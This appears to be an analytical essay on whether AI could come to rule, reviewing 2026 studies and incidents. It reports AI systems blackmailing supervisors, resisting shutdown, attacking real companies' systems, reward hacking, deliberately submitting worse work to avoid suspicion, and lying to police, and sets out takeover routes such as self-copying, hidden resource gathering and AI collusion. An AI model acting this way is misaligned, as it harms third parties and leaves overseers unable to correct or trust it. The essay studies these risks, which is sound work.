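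Some of the models' written reasoning resembles that of Russell's coffee robot. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a model assigned the goal of serving American interests reasoned that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to do so. The researchers had supplied that goal, but most models still used blackmail in a version of the experiment that gave them no explicit goal.

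A wish to survive is only one possible explanation. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in Claude's training. Nearly all its training in good conduct had consisted of conversations, so it had learned little about how to behave as an agent with access to a company's email. They think it relied instead on what it had learned from ordinary text, so it treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Two results support this. The misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It became less common after the researchers trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

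If this explanation is right, the blackmail is poor evidence that Claude wanted to survive. It still counts against the design-choice view, because nobody gave the model a drive to protect itself. The model acted to protect itself because of what people had written about machines. An AI that tried to take over because AIs in stories do so could be as dangerous as one that wanted power.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

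Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. The models fetched the problems one at a time by running a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that fetching the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

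This is less surprising than it sounds, because the models had been told to finish the problems. When the researchers told them in advance to comply with a shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, and 67% when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

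A team at Google DeepMind replied that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. In its own version of the experiment, the team told three models that allowing the shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. The models stopped resisting, even when the team added that it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. When the shutdown came after they had finished the problems, the models also complied every time.

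These results are strong evidence against a general wish to survive, at least in those models. But they fit the coffee robot example well, because the models resisted shutdown during the task, as Russell would predict, and complied once it was finished, as LeCun would predict.

Thorstad also urges caution because nobody would have been harmed if the models had kept running, the experiment used a single task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance. That is a reasonable view of how common the problem is. But the autonomous-rule view is only that a machine could come to rule without anyone intending it, so it matters that a company sold a model that so often ignored a plain request to shut down. DeepMind's remedy also has the same limit as a penalty on the coffee robot's switch, because people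 can clarify an instruction only if they foresee the conflict.

### Models that aim at the grader

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, question how researchers interpret such behaviour. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers studying scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

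The criticism applies well to the blackmail experiment. Despite its apparent precision, the 96% rate measures behaviour in only one invented story. Anthropic's report attributed the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning", which assumes a good deal about what was happening inside the models. The criticism applies less well to the maths test, where changing a sentence in the instructions helped distinguish between explanations.

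Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, designed an experiment that avoids most of these problems. They tested whether reinforcement learning had taught a model to do what its grader rewards even when the developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims at the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

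Researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one copy on each of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who prefer honesty. The second set swapped these preferences, so that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer a finished task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

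| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke the promise more often in the middle column, where the developers preferred honesty, and the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as training went on. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken it less often there.

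Højmark and colleagues also ran comparisons that left out the grader, such as documents in which users preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders another. Over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of the other parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later version was not simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the tested versions of o3 were not the ones OpenAI released. The experiment therefore shows what reinforcement learning can do when nothing counteracts it.

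Training a model to cheat shifts its behaviour further towards the grader's preferences. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. After Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, to do this, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also cite research published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that learning to reward hack made models misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed can prevent some of this harm, so the misbehaviour probably spreads partly because forbidden cheating teaches the model to defy its instructions.

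A model whose goal is approval would not necessarily seek power. As long as people run the grader and judge well, it has a reason to please them. Højmark and colleagues worry about what it would do when nobody is grading or the grader can be fooled. In the extreme case, it might try to take over the process that assigns the reward. They also note that their measurements don't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other aim.

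### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be working in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. It was not told which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

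Anthropic examined three of the cases in depth, partly by rerunning the models from various points and changing the evidence in front of them.

| Model | What it took the target to be | What it did | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, as it repeatedly wrote | Published harmful software and got into a security company's database | It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous |
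| An internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on realising they were real | It usually carried on with the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised this |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account and said it should not have relied so much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and partly to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

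Part of the evidence for bias is that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the original had been told that it was in a simulation, and a reasonable person told the same thing would also need more evidence to conclude otherwise. The reruns in which the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real are more persuasive. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm, but it went on with the attack much as before. In several places it had also noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

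Serious cases seem to have been rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, though in most of them Claude had no comparable opportunity. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes less serious cases that turned up in October, in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world effects and considered them much less severe than the earlier attacks.

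IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a bizarre case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though it had seen nobody. There is little sign here of a desire for power, or of any plan.

### Whether the agents did what people asked

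LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the incidents, which he calls "totally preventable". He told Fortune, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

Anthropic agrees with much of this. It believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It also found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, apart from some attempts to abandon it, and showed no sign of having goals beyond it. They also did not try to hide what they had done. So LeCun is right that these models had no secret ambitions.

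But "what they've been asked to do" can mean the task as worded or as intended. The testers asked for an attack on a fictional target and got attacks on real companies. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory also got what he literally asked for rather than what he meant.

A leak can't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

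The best evidence against LeCun's reading is that different models behave differently on the same test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would attack targets it wasn't authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In Anthropic's simulation of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the agents had merely been carrying out their instructions, models with the same instructions should have behaved alike, so the differences must come from the models, and ultimately from their training.

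The four claims about interference help show what remains in dispute. The developers caused the agents to exist (A), as developers always do. People directed the agents to attack an imaginary target, which is a little like steering (B), but nobody had built them to attack outsiders (C). Someone had plainly left out available precautions (D), by leaving the internet connected or by failing to state what was off limits. LeCun's explanation is a version of D, and D is compatible with machines coming to rule without anyone intending it. His reading is reassuring about the future only if developers will contain much more capable agents better than they contained these.

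Developers can't rely entirely on reading the models' reasoning. Anthropic tested several automated monitors on the incidents, and those that blocked actions as they happened did well. But monitors that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Values that training can instil

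Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that developers can give a model the values they want. They worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested whether the models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation at all. A person asked for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for the sake of a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. This brought the rate almost to zero with 3 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of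 one), compared with about 85 million for examples resembling the test. The quality of the answers mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

This is encouraging for the view that the problem is one of engineering. The model seems to have learned something more general than which acts to avoid, since it improved so much by giving advice to other people. The improvement also persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

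The same experiments show that a good test score can mislead. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the police, was also trained this way. According to Anthropic's summary page, it and every later Claude model had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

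New failures have appeared as old ones have gone away. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail experiment of a year earlier, describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their better remedy would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence and that their methods may work less well on more capable models.

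LeCun and Pinker are right that engineers can shape a machine's motives, but their argument also assumes that the machine won't have motives its engineers don't want. Developers at the leading companies did not want their models to blackmail supervisors or lie to the police, but found out afterwards that the models would.

### From an unfinished task to a lasting aim

Nobody has found a current model with a lasting aim to rule. Good evidence of one would be a model that tried to gain control over people in many unrelated tasks, including tasks where control didn't help, and when it had no reason to think anyone was testing it. Models in the maths test let themselves be switched off when they had nothing left to do. Mythos 5 behaved as though it wanted a piece of secret information. In its risk report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it doesn't believe the model has "dangerous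 coherent goals", though it had seen the model misbehave to complete tasks.

How reassuring this is depends on why the aim is missing. If training tends to produce systems that pursue only the task they are given, a superintelligence might do the same. But today's agents could not seize power if they tried, so their not trying is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. A model that aims for its grader's approval would also pass most tests of good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

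Greater ability does not necessarily make the problem of unintended goals worse. The newer Claude models reason with less bias than the older ones, and GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets where its predecessor often did not. An AI that understands people better may also need fewer explicit instructions about what they would object to. However, Anthropic did not foresee the Mythos 5 incident from its pre-release tests, and developers might not get a chance to learn from a similar incident with a superintelligence.

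A system could also come to rule only because ruling helped it finish a task. The agents in Anthropic's incidents spent between 10 and 34 hours on a single exercise, and some disregarded other people's property throughout. If a superintelligence had the task of keeping a country's economy growing for fifty years, and treated human objections as Mythos 5 treated the signs that its targets were real, it would have a reason to keep people from interfering for fifty years. The incidents don't show whether it could, because Mythos 5 had no means of stopping anyone from ending its test.

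## Whether a superintelligence could win power and keep it

A superintelligence that cared as little about people's objections as Mythos 5 did would threaten human control only if it had the means to resist people. Whether it would have those means is a separate question from what it would want, so we can assume for now that it would want to rule.

### Whether anyone could build one

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, think the question will never arise. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue that an AI which equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their book is now in its second edition, but its core argument has not changed since the first, which Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, set out in steps. Slightly simplified, it runs as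 follows:

1. AI uses mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer intelligence at the human level is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine as intelligent as a human being.
6. So nobody can engineer a more intelligent one, and machines will never rule the world.

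William Rapaport, a computer scientist who works on AI, objects to premise 1 because he thinks the aim of AI is to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, by whatever method. He also notes that a model of the brain's *functions* need not be a model of the brain.

"Complex system" in premise 2 is a technical term. Such a system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging it over space and time loses information. Landgrebe and Smith give turbulence as one of the simplest examples. Rapaport grants that the brain is complex in this sense but asks whether thinking has to be complex too. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith come close to *defining* a complex system as one that nobody can predictively model. If so, premise 4 is true by definition, and premise 2 needs much more support than it gets.

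Premise 3 is the weakest. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and a machine could likewise solve the problems people solve without copying their methods. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Rapaport's main reply concerns premise 4. "Nobody can model complex systems" might mean that no known method works, or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim and say they are making it. Their example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. But Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to say that leaders in the field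 have ruled out the kind of revolution AI would need. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He concludes that they have shown, at most, that human-level AI is impossible in practice with present mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith also ask for more precision than the task requires. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Even turbulence is partly predictable. LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe neural networks that learn to predict its general properties at a coarse scale, which is sometimes all an engineer needs. Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is that the errors in any approximation of a complex system grow exponentially. That limits how far ahead a machine could predict, but it limits people too, and people have often seized power without being able to predict much. Rapaport remarks that a machine might rule the world even if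 it couldn't understand a pun.

The mathematical results of 2026 weaken this argument less than one might expect. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can handle rule-bound "logic systems", and proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show that AI can predict what a person will say next. The results do count against premise 3, because the systems that produced them did some of the hardest thinking there is without emulating a human brain. They also make it riskier to rely on expert judgments about what is impossible. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could solve two basic problems substantially faster than the known algorithms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), with a proof that originally came from an Anthropic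 model. The improvement was tiny (in one case an exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992), but under the assumptions no reduction in the exponents was possible.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport makes the narrower claim that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create a superintelligence. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said online that the types of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Even if he is right, another company or method might succeed.

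### The case that it could win

A would-be ruler of the world needs what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that might produce one: improving AI, making long-term plans, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. An AI good enough at improving AI could acquire the other five.

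In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, argue that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would win than how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that people who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

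The chess comparison is weak because both players start with the same pieces. A program that started with only its king and pawns would lose to a good club player, however well it calculated. A new superintelligence would have no land, army or legal rights, and it would run on someone else's computers. The gorilla comparison is also weak, since one unarmed person in a forest does not rule the gorillas there. People gained their advantage over other animals through their numbers and through tools and knowledge built up over thousands of years.

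In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumes that it takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train the first such system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

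Karnofsky's assumptions, adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are very uncertain. If running each copy took ten times as much computing, the same machines could run only about 30 million copies, which would still be an enormous workforce. A more serious problem is that a large workforce does not necessarily have power. Three hundred million copies that owned nothing, and whose operator could shut them down by turning off the electricity, would not rule anyone.

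On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence that a leading developer takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't help settle whether an AI could win power.

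To win power from such a weak start, a superintelligence would have to acquire resources, survive attempts to remove it, overcome rival AIs, and secure the labour that keeps chips, power stations and factories working.

### Resources and the limits of planning

Karnofsky thinks an AI could acquire resources with the help of human allies. It might recruit them with money, threats or lies, or with an honest promise to treat them well once it was in charge. These allies could rent computers and buy property on its behalf. Since everything would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to tell that anything was wrong.

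Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), doubt that superior intelligence would help much with such a long campaign. The two computer scientists expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own merits. But nobody can be confident that a strategy for a company or a country is good until years have passed and many other people have reacted to it. Weather forecasting shows the same pattern. Complex models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks for later dates, until no amount of computing improves the forecast.

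Barak and Edelman find some support in Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, but earned only a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They also think an AI with long-term goals would compete not with unaided people but with people helped by AI systems that are excellent engineers and advisers and have no such goals. They don't expect the AI to have an insurmountable advantage.

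The Swedish scores are weak evidence about a superintelligence because they cover only a small part of the human range. A better reply is that gaining resources may not require an elaborate strategy. Earning money, breaking into a computer and designing a better chip are the kinds of short-term work Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at. Intricate schemes suffer when the future is hard to predict, but a sensible planner can still gather money and computing power, which are nearly always useful whatever happens. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that an AI would need only one strategy that worked, so the sceptic has to show that every strategy would fail.

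Barak and Edelman's argument works well against stories in which an AI foresees every human response years in advance. They also point out that people would have the advantage of starting with nearly all the world's wealth and could use AI to add to it.

### Surviving attempts at removal

LeCun's suggestion that people could physically attack a dangerous machine is most convincing early on, while the machine runs in a building whose owners know it is there. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug. They write that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet like a virus, persuade people to leave it running, or gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems.

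Today's largest models would find it harder to spread than a computer virus does. A virus runs on almost any computer, while these models need many specialised chips, most of them in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice if someone else is using it. This protection could weaken because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, models at any given level of performance keep becoming more efficient.

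Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do once a hostile AI had spread around the world. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers three measures that one country might be able to take alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
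- A shutdown of the internet would cut off essential services, and it would probably be incomplete because data can take so many routes.
- A specialised AI could hunt down the hostile one. No such AI exists, and it might get out of control itself.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore paramount.

Vermeer's paper is good evidence that people should act before an AI has spread, but much weaker evidence that an AI could spread, because he assumes that it already has and that it can keep running without human maintainers. He also sets aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would matter most in the early stages.

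Early action depends on somebody noticing the threat. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would affect how other countries responded. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people who have put up with a government for years start fighting once they see a chance of winning together. He also imagines that an AI could build a base strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

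An AI would be most vulnerable between its first openly hostile act and the time it had a secure base, so it would have a strong reason to behave well until it had one. The incidents of 2026 give little idea of how soon people would notice an AI that was hiding its actions, because Anthropic's agents did not try to hide what they had done.

### Rival and defensive AIs

LeCun has long argued that people could use one AI to stop another. In the 2016 post that Muehlhauser quotes, he proposed a "Narrow" AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a hostile general one. He thought it would be much better at attacking than the general AI at defending itself, noting that a $30 toy can beat a person at chess.

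The toy wins because its opponent may only move chess pieces. A general AI could build specialised tools to defend itself, or go after the people who operated the narrow one. LeCun's idea works better for protecting particular targets than for hunting down a general AI. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI assistants could mathematically prove the security of much more software. But such proofs don't protect against someone who bribes or deceives the person with the password. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic that safeguards could protect American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. The essay points out that safeguards that could do this would also help against a person or company that used a superintelligence to seize power.

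If many companies and governments have powerful AI, each system might keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this fails if the AIs prefer to cooperate against people. The total strength of the AIs would then matter more than how many owners they had, and the systems people relied on for defence might join the attack.

How likely this is depends on how different the AIs are. Copies of one model share whatever goals its training produced, so they would agree easily, and a company gets little protection from using copies of a model to monitor that same model. There may also be few different models. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Rodriguez interviewed, imagines one to five companies that each run up to three leading AIs in a million copies. In that case, he says, "there's basically 10 minds" that decide almost everything.

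AIs from different companies might fail to cooperate in taking power, because they might want incompatible things and each would have to trust the others to share power afterward. One of them might gain more by warning people and accepting a reward. Human conspirators face the same difficulty, though, and some succeed. Karnofsky shows that a balance of power could fail, but he gives no strong reason to expect AIs from rival companies to cooperate. People could make such cooperation less likely by using models with different origins to check one another.

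### How quickly an AI could pull ahead

A rival AI is a useful check only if it is nearly as capable. If one system improved itself fast enough, it could become far more capable than the others before anyone reacted. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion implies that this could happen. But even if each machine can design a better one, each improvement might take longer than the last, so an explosion doesn't necessarily follow.

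Suppose the first improvement takes a year. If each generation of AI supplies four times as much research labour as the last, and each improvement needs twice as much work as the last, successive improvements take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The whole series would fit into two years if nothing else slowed it down. If each generation instead supplies twice the labour and each improvement needs four times the work, the improvements take 12, 24 and 48 months, and there is no intelligence explosion.

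Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, expects something more like the slow case. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip has recently taken about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks, such as experiments that can't be sped up, and faster computers don't make a system proportionally more intelligent. Barak and Edelman add that if AI improves mainly through more data and computing power, a system can't get far by rewriting its own code. It would need more chips, which are harder to acquire unnoticed.

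MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the growth in AI labour to outweigh these obstacles. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than ever before. They think this could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expect much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

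*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, is the best evidence so far about an AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

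This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes little difference to AI research. It doesn't refute Thorstad, who doubts that growth could keep accelerating for long, and one doubling at one company is compatible with either series of generations. Progress may also be faster on well-specified tasks than on the vaguer ones a takeover would involve.

A superintelligence that led in research would still have to turn that lead into practical power. Rendall and colleagues report that some sceptics think even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can benefit much. These are good reasons to doubt that one AI could dominate the world within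 weeks of its creation. They are less reassuring about Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems spread through the economy for years and don't need to surprise anyone until the end.

### The labour behind the machines

An AI runs on chips, which eventually fail, and it needs constant electricity. People mine the materials, run the factories, repair the power lines and replace broken parts. An AI that destroyed or lost this workforce before it could do without it would also destroy itself.

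Vermeer came to a similar conclusion in an earlier RAND study, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI conclusively threatened human survival. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the planet. They judged that even a war using all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They could not rule out extinction by disease or extreme warming, but thought either would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident.

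They found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people once society had collapsed. They thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that seizing power seldom requires killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI that had gained control of humanity could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next.

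This is a good reply if the question is whether an AI could rule. Vermeer's study covered only extinction, so it isn't evidence that people would keep control. Ruling is in one respect easier than extermination, because a ruler can leave people alive to do the work, while an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to manage without them. But the Dutch example also shows that a surrender doesn't guarantee lasting control. Germany had an army in the Netherlands and relied on Dutch officials and workers to keep the country running, but it lost the country five years later.

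### From winning to ruling

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume wondered why the many submit so easily to the few. The governed are always stronger than their governors, so he thought governors must ultimately depend on opinion. Even a despot who treats his subjects like animals has to keep the loyalty of the soldiers who guard him. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie had made a similar point in the sixteenth century. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and borrows the rest from the people he oppresses. Five or six men influence the tyrant and control six hundred others, who in turn control six thousand. La Boétie argued that the tyrant would fall if people stopped serving him.

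An AI without machines to work for it would depend on people, as a tyrant does. It could threaten them and watch them more closely than any secret police, but they would still have to run its power stations. To get rid of it, people would need to coordinate a strike rather than defeat it by force. Tyrants survive because everyone fears that nobody else will join a strike, and coordinating one would be harder still if the AI could read everyone's messages. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, since a clever adult can fail to talk a toddler out of a toy. But an AI that could pay wages and punish disobedience would not need to manipulate people into working for it.

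If machines could do the physical work, a ruling AI would not have to fear a strike, just as the leader of a human coup would not if he had obedient robots. Kokotajlo expects that in the future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Robots in 2026 are far from that point. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). Real robots do better at narrower work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind described a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

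Even a 96% success rate is too low for an economy without people. A robot that succeeded at each step 96% of the time would complete a 20-step repair without a mistake only 44% of the time. It could retry some steps, but it may not get a second attempt after a mistake with a high-voltage cable. The Mercedes robot also worked in a factory that people had built and could maintain. In an economy without people, machines would have to build and repair the robots and everything that goes into them.

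These results are for the robots of 2026. A superintelligence could presumably design better ones, but people would still have to build the first of them. Karnofsky thinks they would do so without being persuaded, because robots would be profitable, and that they would put AI in charge of large numbers of robots and weapons for the same reason. An AI that was willing to wait could leave this, the hardest part of its plan, to companies. Its need for human labour would then delay its rule but not prevent it, unless people deliberately kept doing some essential work themselves.

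### Whose help an AI would need

With the technology of 2026, an AI could not maintain itself without people. It would most need electricians, miners, engineers and factory workers, few of whom develop AI. They could help the AI without realizing, since someone who repairs a power line does not know what every computer the line powers is doing.

Strangers could also help the AI acquire resources and hide from removal. Someone might rent servers to what looked like an investment firm, or accept a well-paid job from an employer he never met. The developers matter more at the beginning, because they usually control the computers on which the AI first runs and have the best chance of stopping it. But they could help it by failing to notice what it was doing, the kind of omission covered by claim D. Rival AIs are the only obstacle an AI might overcome without human help, by outpacing them or making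 a deal with them.

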